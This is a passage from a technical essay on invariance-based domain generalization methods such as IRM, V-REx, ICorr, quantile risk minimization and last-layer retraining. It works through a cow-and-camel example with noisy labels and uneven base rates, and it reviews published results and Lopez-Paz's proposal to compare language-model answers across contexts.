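Part of the loss in accuracy came from defining "causal" to exclude the anti-causal columns, which are effects of the label, like a cow's horns when "cow" names a species. Adding them to the causal columns improved accuracy in new domains. The causal sets were also sometimes very small. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt kept 5 of 7,491 columns, so the difference in accuracy partly reflects how much information each model had.

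On the eight tasks that had enough training domains, methods such as IRM, V-REx and the AND-mask typically scored in the same range as ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal columns. Similar scores do not show that the methods had found those columns, since a model can reach the same accuracy in other ways.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the link between several of the causal columns and the label also changed between domains. Nastl and Hardt had not checked for this before including those columns. On this reading, the experiment shows that the assumptions behind causal generalization failed, and leaves open whether causal predictors generalize better when the assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt had said much the same about the assumptions. The reply matters more for invariance methods, because it shows that a method that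 rejects every feature whose link with the label changes would have rejected some causes in real data, just as it would reject the cow's shape when one country has worse labels.

### A loss that grass cannot explain

In 2026, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues used the same division of columns in *When Shifts Happen* and trained both ordinary and invariance methods on each set.

| Method | Causal columns, familiar domains | Causal columns, new domains | All columns, familiar domains | All columns, new domains |
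|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 81.2% | 69.9% | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 80.5% | 69.7% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% | 61.2% | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 54.4% | 56.6% | 59.7% | 63.1% |

When trained on only the causal columns, IRM scored 12.6 points below the plain network in familiar domains, and V-REx scored 26.1 points below it. Reliance on non-causal features like grass cannot explain these gaps, because the experimenters had already removed the non-causal columns, and because such features normally raise accuracy in familiar domains. Either the penalties weakened the models' use of the causal features, or the training went badly in some other way. Of the results on real data described here, this comes closest to showing that the penalties make models discard causal features. To settle the question, researchers could examine the trained models' weights,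 or retrain the models with a weaker penalty to see whether the accuracy returned.

Nastl and Hardt's results with the arguably causal columns qualify their conclusion. Using those columns, the plain network reached 73.8% in new domains, slightly more than with every column, and the boosted trees came within 0.3 points of their best score. Much of the causal set's disadvantage may therefore come from causes that a strict definition left out.

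Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to hidden confounding. Suppose that wealth affects both education and the risk of diabetes but is missing from the data, and that some regions are richer than others. The link between education and diabetes can then differ between regions even if education has the same effect everywhere. Other columns that correlate with wealth help a model correct for the difference, although they do not cause diabetes. Grass helped in the same way in the earlier example of a region with less pasture.

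### Text with planted shortcuts

IRM does much better when researchers plant a shortcut and make its strength vary between training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, from November 2026, tests it on book reviews that readers found helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. The experimenters created a shortcut by inserting a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", by letting a hidden factor influence both the label and the inserted word, or by selecting texts so that a property such as length matched the label. In the first and third cases, the shortcut matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They reversed the shortcut for the test.

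IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gain was on plot descriptions with an inserted word, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse. Much of that loss is expected when a model stops using a useful clue, and it is not evidence that the model lost anything causal.

The conditions favoured the penalty. A pretrained language model turned each text into 768 numbers, and the experimenters trained only a linear classifier on those numbers, so the network could not build new features to get around the penalty. They also chose the penalty weight by accuracy on reversed data, which nobody would have in a real application.

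Their search results are less one-sided than the main result. When the shortcut came from a hidden factor, ERM beat IRM at all four penalty weights, at every level of label noise and on all three kinds of text. At the weight they adopted, ERM led by 2.3 to 5.4 points. When the shortcut was a word inserted into news articles, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% with clean labels, but with a quarter of the labels wrong, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%. IRM's advantage on the news articles therefore depended on labels noisy enough to make the shortcut attractive.

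The noise and the class proportions were the same in both environments, so the study does not test the situations in which the features of the cow fail the invariance condition. According to its appendices, IRM "systematically fails" if the hidden factor's effect on the label varies between environments, and a change in class proportions conflicts with the requirement that one classifier be best in every environment.

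Another experiment tested a more natural shortcut, gender, using short biographies labelled by profession. Models had to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. The link between profession and gender was 99% in one training environment, 80% in the other, and reversed in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing. A model could get that score because it has learned almost nothing about the two professions, or because its remaining reliance on gender roughly cancels out what it has learned about them.

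### Measuring both errors at once

The last experiment in the text study comes closest to separating the two errors. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 5% of the training reviews, the experimenters replaced an actor's name, usually putting Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name always matched the sentiment in one environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other. The experimenters then tested with three versions of every review.

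| Version of the review | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Actor matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Actor contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Accuracy on the original reviews measures how well a model classifies the text without a planted name, and IRM lost 4.3 points there. The drop in accuracy from the original to the contradictory version measures how far a name can mislead the model. That drop was 18.5 points for ERM and 4.5 for IRM. IRM had become less sensitive to the shortcut but also worse at the real task, and an overall accuracy figure would not have separated these two effects.

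The 4.5-point average understates how much the names still mattered, because it combines opposite effects that partly cancel. Putting Morgan Freeman into a negative review lowered IRM's accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler into a positive one raised it by 5.1. With a weaker penalty of 10, IRM had slightly better overall accuracy than ERM (74.5% versus 73.9%), but most of the sensitivity to names remained.

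IRM could have lost the 4.3 points without rejecting words such as "dull" or "moving" as unstable. The language model was frozen, so everything it had extracted from the reviews was still available, and IRM changed only the weights on it. Some of those 768 numbers may encode both the names and real expressions of sentiment, so reducing their weight to suppress the names would also weaken the sentiment. Similarly, an image network that represents grass and cows with overlapping features could lose some information about the cow when it learns to ignore the grass.

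### An IRM author's assessment

On December 2, 2026, Lopez-Paz wrote in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited". He cites DomainBed and the theoretical objections of Rosenfeld's and Kamath's teams. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* drew a similar conclusion in 2025, but it also relies on DomainBed, so it adds little independent evidence.

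Lopez-Paz gives two reasons for the disappointing results. A label such as "cow" carries only a few bits of information, so many different rules fit the same labels. The exact IRM problem is also too hard to solve, so researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1. These reasons explain why the right invariant rule is hard to find, but they don't cover the case in which the relationship between the cow's features and the label changes across environments. In that case, even an exact solution to the IRM problem would discard those features.

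He still thinks invariance is the right goal and expects language models to be better suited to it, because they can write out their reasoning. A classifier outputs only a label such as "waterbird", but a written explanation might mention the water in the background, if the explanation reflects how the model actually reached its answer. He proposes asking a model the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common, but he reports no experiment.

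Comparing perspectives could repeat both errors. Lopez-Paz warns that comparing too many may leave an empty answer, much as a classifier collapses when no feature is stable enough. A mistake that runs through the model's whole training corpus would appear from every perspective and survive, just as grass would survive as a feature if it looked the same in every country.

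## Changes that keep the features of the cow

When one environment has worse labels or fewer cows than another, the most direct way to protect a method that compares environments is to repair the data first.

### Correcting the labels

Someone who knows each country's error rate can undo its effect without finding a single wrong label. If annotators label a share ε₁ of the cows and a share ε₀ of the camels correctly, then

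P(cow | feature) = [P(label "cow" | feature) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives this formula for labels that a model has guessed, but it works equally well for annotators' labels. In the two countries with 5% and 20% wrong labels, an image with the cow's shape had a 95% and an 80% chance, respectively, of being labeled "cow". The formula turns these into (0.95 + 0.95 − 1)/0.9 = 1 and (0.8 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 1, so the shape satisfies the invariance condition again. If the ground depends on the actual animal, the formula also recovers the true chance that an animal on grass is a cow, which is 85% in both countries. Grass then satisfies the condition too, but IRM selects the shape because it predicts better.

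The formula assumes that, for a given animal, mistakes are equally common whether or not the feature is present. If annotators guess from the background, so that grass matches 85% of the recorded labels, the formula gives 89% in the first country and 108% in the second. A probability above 100% is impossible, so it is at least a sign that something is wrong. The error rates also have to be roughly right. Using a rate of 15% for the second country would give 93% for the cow's shape there, which leaves about half of the original gap. Rechecking 200 pictures by hand would estimate a 20% error rate with a standard error of about 3 points.

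Finding the individual wrong labels is harder, since they are easily confused with unusual pictures such as cows on beaches. One recent approach corrects a label using the labels of similar pictures. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that this fails when the mistakes are concentrated in a rare group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and all 50 belong to the 100 cows on sand. The overall error rate is only 5%, but half of the cows on sand are labelled "camel", and so are the similar pictures of real camels on sand.

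Jo and colleagues weight pictures instead of relabelling them. They take a small reference set with correct labels and known backgrounds, and give extra weight in it to rare groups such as cows on sand. They then find the way to move the training pictures onto this set with the least total distance, where distance is measured between features from a pretrained network and no picture may move to a different label. This gives each training picture a number fᵢ, which is high if counting that picture more would raise the total distance. The picture's training weight is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how much the weights differ. A camel labelled "cow" should be far from the reference cows and so count for little. Jo and colleagues report higher accuracy on the worst group than earlier methods, including when the wrong labels were concentrated in rare groups. But if the network's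 features mostly describe the ground, a camel on sand labelled "cow" will be close to the reference cows on sand, which have extra weight, and its own weight will go up.

### Rebalancing cows and camels

When cows are rarer in one region, the usual remedy is to balance the classes. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this: discard pictures of the more common class, draw the rarer class more often during training, or multiply the rarer class's errors by a constant. In the camel region, with 100 cows and 900 camels, the constant is 9. The 90 cows with the low, stocky outline then count as 810, against 90 camels with the same outline, so cows make up 90% of the weighted animals with that outline, as in the mixed region. Discarding camels gives the same percentage but removes 800 of the 1,000 pictures.

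Balancing can also change whether the background passes. In the example of a region with less pasture, 90% of the animals on grass were cows in both regions. After balancing, the figures are 90% and 95%, so the background fails and the outline passes. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with unequal classes, balancing instead made colour perfectly stable. Balancing changes nothing in the example of countries with uneven label quality, because half of the recorded labels there are already "cow". A model trained on balanced data also overestimates the chance of a cow wherever cows are rare, so anyone using it there has to correct for the local base rate.

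### Holding a different quantity constant

Jin and colleagues keep the data as they are and change the penalty. Their method, ICorr, minimizes

λ · Var(ρₑ) + Σₑ Rₑ, with ρₑ = the average of (f(x) − f̄ₑ) · y in environment e,

where f(x) is the model's score for a picture, f̄ₑ is its average score in that environment and y is the label. They call ρₑ a correlation, although it is strictly a covariance, since they do not divide by the spread of the scores and labels. If snow or camera noise adds a random amount to the score, independently of the label, ρₑ stays the same, even though the error and the best classifier both change.

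In a two-feature simulation with noisy images, ICorr learned the ideal rule, which uses shape alone, while IRMv1 and V-REx collapsed. On Colored MNIST, ICorr's average accuracy was 68.3% without noise, 53.7% with moderate noise in one training environment, and 44.2% with strong noise. Both noisy results are about 11 points better than V-REx's, but 44.2% is worse than guessing, and the 100 runs with moderate noise ranged from 26.7% to 69.4%.

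ICorr still penalises the cow's shape when labels are wrong, because wrong labels change y itself. With 5% wrong labels in one country and 20% in the other, a model with weight a on the cow's shape has ρₑ of 0.9a and 0.6a. ICorr's penalty then equals that of V-REx and shrinks the cow's weight in the same way. If grass follows the recorded label, a model that uses only the ground has no ICorr penalty, so a strong penalty selects it. Dividing ρₑ by the spreads to get a true correlation would stop the shrinking, because the values would be 0.9 and 0.6 however small a became. But the correlation for grass would be 0.7 in both countries, so a strong penalty would still favour grass.

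ICorr also works poorly when base rates are unequal. Even for a perfect cow detector, ρₑ is 1 in the mixed region and 0.36 in the camel region, so the classes need balancing first.

Another option is to match the features across environments within each label, which helps when only the base rates differ. The table compares the three conditions, with the cow's shape as the example for wrong labels and the stocky outline as the example for differing base rates.

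| Quantity that should stay constant | 5% and 20% wrong labels | Cows in 50% and 10% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the label "cow", given the feature | 95% and 80% | 90% and 50% |
| ICorr's ρₑ, for scores of +1 and −1 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.29 |
| Share of pictures labelled "cow" that show the feature | 95% and 80% | 90% and 90% |

None of these conditions keeps the features of the cow when label quality is uneven. There is also little evidence that matching features within each class helps on real photographs. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) lists an average accuracy of 77.5% on VLCS for both ERM and CDANN, a method that matches features in this way.

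### Invariance in most places

A looser threshold for the AND-mask or a smaller penalty for IRM keeps more of the cow, but usually more of the grass as well. Eastwood and colleagues relax the requirement differently. They treat environments as random draws from a larger population and look for a model that does well in most of them. Their objective, quantile risk minimization, is to find the model f with the smallest t such that

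P(Rᵉ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α,

where Rᵉ(f) is the model's error in a randomly drawn environment. With α = 0.9, the model may do badly in a tenth of the environments. In practice, the algorithm fits a smooth curve to the errors in the training environments, reads off the α-quantile and adjusts the model to lower it.

Suppose nine countries have 5% wrong labels and a tenth has 20%, while grass matches 85% of the recorded labels everywhere. A model that uses the cow's shape has an error of 5% in the nine countries and 20% in the tenth, while a model that uses the grass has an error of 15% in all ten. If the smooth curve is a normal distribution, one of the options in the paper, the quantiles are as follows.

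| α | Estimated error, cow's shape | Estimated error, ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 12.6% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 17.5% | 15% |

The method keeps the features of the cow for any α below about 0.96, whereas strict invariance would keep those of the ground. But if the pictures came from only two countries, one with 5% of labels wrong and one with 20%, the method would switch to the ground at an α of about 0.59. With so few environments, α is a poor indicator of how many new countries the model will work in.

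Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset with 243 training cameras, 48 test cameras and 182 species. With α = 0.9, the average loss on the test cameras was 0.98, compared with 1.31 for ERM and 1.53 for IRM. The loss at the 90th percentile of cameras was 1.81, compared with 2.73 for ERM and 2.36 for IRM. These results are encouraging, and the data are close to the cow example, but they don't show which features the model used. On five DomainBed datasets with only four or six environments each, the advantage over ERM was under one point.

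Colored MNIST required almost complete invariance. Eastwood and colleagues searched only values of α between 1 − e^(−100) and 1 − e^(−1000), and started from a network already trained with ERM. The method reached 71.4% accuracy, about the same as V-REx. As α approaches 1, training favours equal errors in every environment, so the method, like V-REx, favours an effect of the target over a cause when the noise in the target varies. Eastwood and colleagues defend that choice for people who want steady performance, because the error of the causal rule grows without limit as the target gets noisier. The defence is weaker for cows, because steady agreement with wrong labels doesn't help someone who wants to know which animal is in the picture.

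### Learning first and choosing later

A penalty during training can weaken the cow's features before the network has learned them properly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, let ordinary training finish first:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns features into an answer, and freeze the rest.
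3. Fit a new last layer to a small set in which every combination of label and background is equally common.

In the balanced set, half of the animals on grass are cows, so the ground alone does not predict the label. The method never compares environments, so it does not discard the cow's features for failing an invariance test.

Retraining the last layer requires the network to have already learned the features of the object itself, and on Waterbirds it had. An ERM network scored 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 94% on grey. In their main comparison, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a harder test, each image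 had a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the retrained last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks.

Hill and colleagues traced the benefit mainly to the balanced data. Retraining did no better than ERM when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set. Researchers therefore need a record of the backgrounds, or a substitute for one, to balance the data. Better accuracy on the worst group also doesn't mean that the shortcut is gone. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that the method could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

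The balanced set also needs correct labels. If 85% of the animals in the country with 20% wrong labels are on their usual ground, and the labelling mistakes don't depend on the ground, then 145 of its 1,000 pictures show sand and are labelled "cow", but 85 of those show camels. Balancing by recorded label gives extra weight to this mostly mislabelled group. A last layer fitted to the balanced set would give a clear cow on sand a 91% chance of the label "cow" and a clear cow on grass only 62%. It would still classify both animals correctly, but it would treat grass as evidence against a cow, and would probably classify a blurred animal on grass as a camel.

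Automatic feature reweighting, one of the variants that Hill and colleagues examine, doesn't need background labels. It weights each held-out picture by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the ERM model assigns to the recorded label, and also adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. The extra weight helps if the low-probability picture is a cow on a beach, but hurts if it is a camel mislabelled "cow".

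### Using grass again in a new country

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* keeps the unstable features and relearns how to use them in each new place, without labels from there. The method first trains a stable predictor, for instance with IRM, and learns a separate set of unstable features. In the new place, the stable predictor assigns a label to each picture, and a second model learns to predict these labels from the ground in the picture. The formula for wrong labels then corrects for their errors.

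Suppose guesses based on shape are right for 80% of cows and 80% of camels, and only 10% of the animals on grass in the new country are cows. The stable predictor will label 26% of the animals on grass as cows (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%). The formula then gives (0.26 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 0.10, the correct figure. If cows and camels are equally common there, an animal whose shape gives it an 80% chance of being a cow now has a 31% chance on grass and a 97% chance on sand.

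On Colored MNIST, this adjustment raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled data from the test environment. On PACS, it raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in each of the four picture styles. The guarantee assumes that shape and ground are independent once the animal is known, but the method also did well in a simulation that violated this assumption.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* thus recovers the accuracy that a model loses by ignoring grass, but not the features of the cow if the model has discarded those too. After a collapse, the model's guesses are no better than chance, so the formula's divisor, ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, is zero. If uneven labels made IRM keep the features of the ground instead of the cow, the guesses would be based on the ground. In a country where most cows stand on sand, the second model would then learn to label cow-shaped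 animals as camels.

### Choosing the environments

Whoever organizes the labelling can prevent some of these problems with little extra work by having each of the two annotation teams label half of each country's pictures. Both countries then have 12.5% wrong labels, and a picture with the cow's shape has an 87.5% chance of being labelled "cow" in either country. The countries' backgrounds still differ, as an invariance method requires.

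There is no general procedure for finding such environments. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who wrote that in the social sciences there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments. He notes that people mostly choose them by hand. One exception he names is XRM, a 2024 algorithm that discovers environments automatically from data.

Discovering environments automatically could itself make label quality uneven. Many methods for data without group labels use a first model's errors to find the exceptions. Suppose someone used this approach in the country with an 85% match between animal and ground, splitting the pictures into one environment where the rule "green means cow" is right and another where it is wrong.

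| Share of pictures labelled "cow" | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 100% | 0% |
| Cow's shape, all labels correct | 100% | 100% |
| Cow's shape, 20% of labels wrong at random | 96% | 41% |

This split is ideal when the labels are correct, because grass looks as unstable as possible and the cow's shape passes the invariance test. But if some labels are wrong, the split puts most of the mistakes in one environment, and the cow's shape fails by 55 points even though the annotators were equally careless everywhere.

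*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* exaggerates the differences between environments that are too similar, without collecting new pictures. It adds up the environments' penalties using weights that sum to 1 but may be negative, and trains the model to reduce the largest such total. For example, if cows appear in 80% of one country's grass pictures and 90% of another's, weights of 2 and −1 simulate a country where they appear in 70%. If 20% of the labels are wrong in the first country and 5% in the second, the same weights simulate one where 35% are wrong, so the method also exaggerates differences in label quality.

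To make the penalties combine in this way, the paper squares the derivative for each picture before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages before squaring. For the one-feature cow model with half the squared error, the new penalty is a²[(a − m)² + 1 − m²], where m is 1 minus twice the share of wrong labels. If some labels are wrong, the penalty is zero only at a = 0, even when the error rate is the same in every environment. The paper reports better accuracy than other versions of IRM on four image datasets, but the formula is a reason for caution when labels are noisy.

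### One question in many contexts

Lopez-Paz proposes comparing a language model's answers across contexts, such as a profession, a framing or a language, instead of across environments. The model itself lists the contexts that might change its answer. For a patient's symptoms, these might be the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. An existing technique, self-consistency, asks the same question repeatedly in one context and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz instead varies the context and keeps only what the answers share. If they share nothing, he wants the model to abstain.

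His warning about using too many contexts also applies to the strict AND-mask. Suppose the answer from each perspective independently has a 95% chance of including a correct diagnosis. The chance that every answer includes it is 77% with 5 answers, 36% with 20 and 8% with 50. One mistaken answer that omits the diagnosis is enough to remove it, much as a few pictures labelled "cow" with no cow in them can block updates to the cow's features. Keeping whatever most of the answers share would save the diagnosis, but also any common mistake, just as a loose threshold lets grass through.

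Lopez-Paz also suggests training the model further on the shared answers so that it can keep learning from its users. He warns against using periods of time as the environments, because the method would then discard new patterns as unstable. After an election, for example, the correct answer to "Who is the president?" changes, so last year's answers and this year's have no name in common. The stocky outline failed for a similar reason when cows were rarer in one region, even though it was still good evidence of a cow.

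He recommends using unrelated groups of users as environments instead. That works for the new president once everyone has heard the result. Until then, 95% of the answers from one group might name the new president, but only 80% of those from another. The correct answer would then vary as much between groups as the cow's shape did between environments with 5% and 20% wrong labels, and a strict invariance test would reject it.
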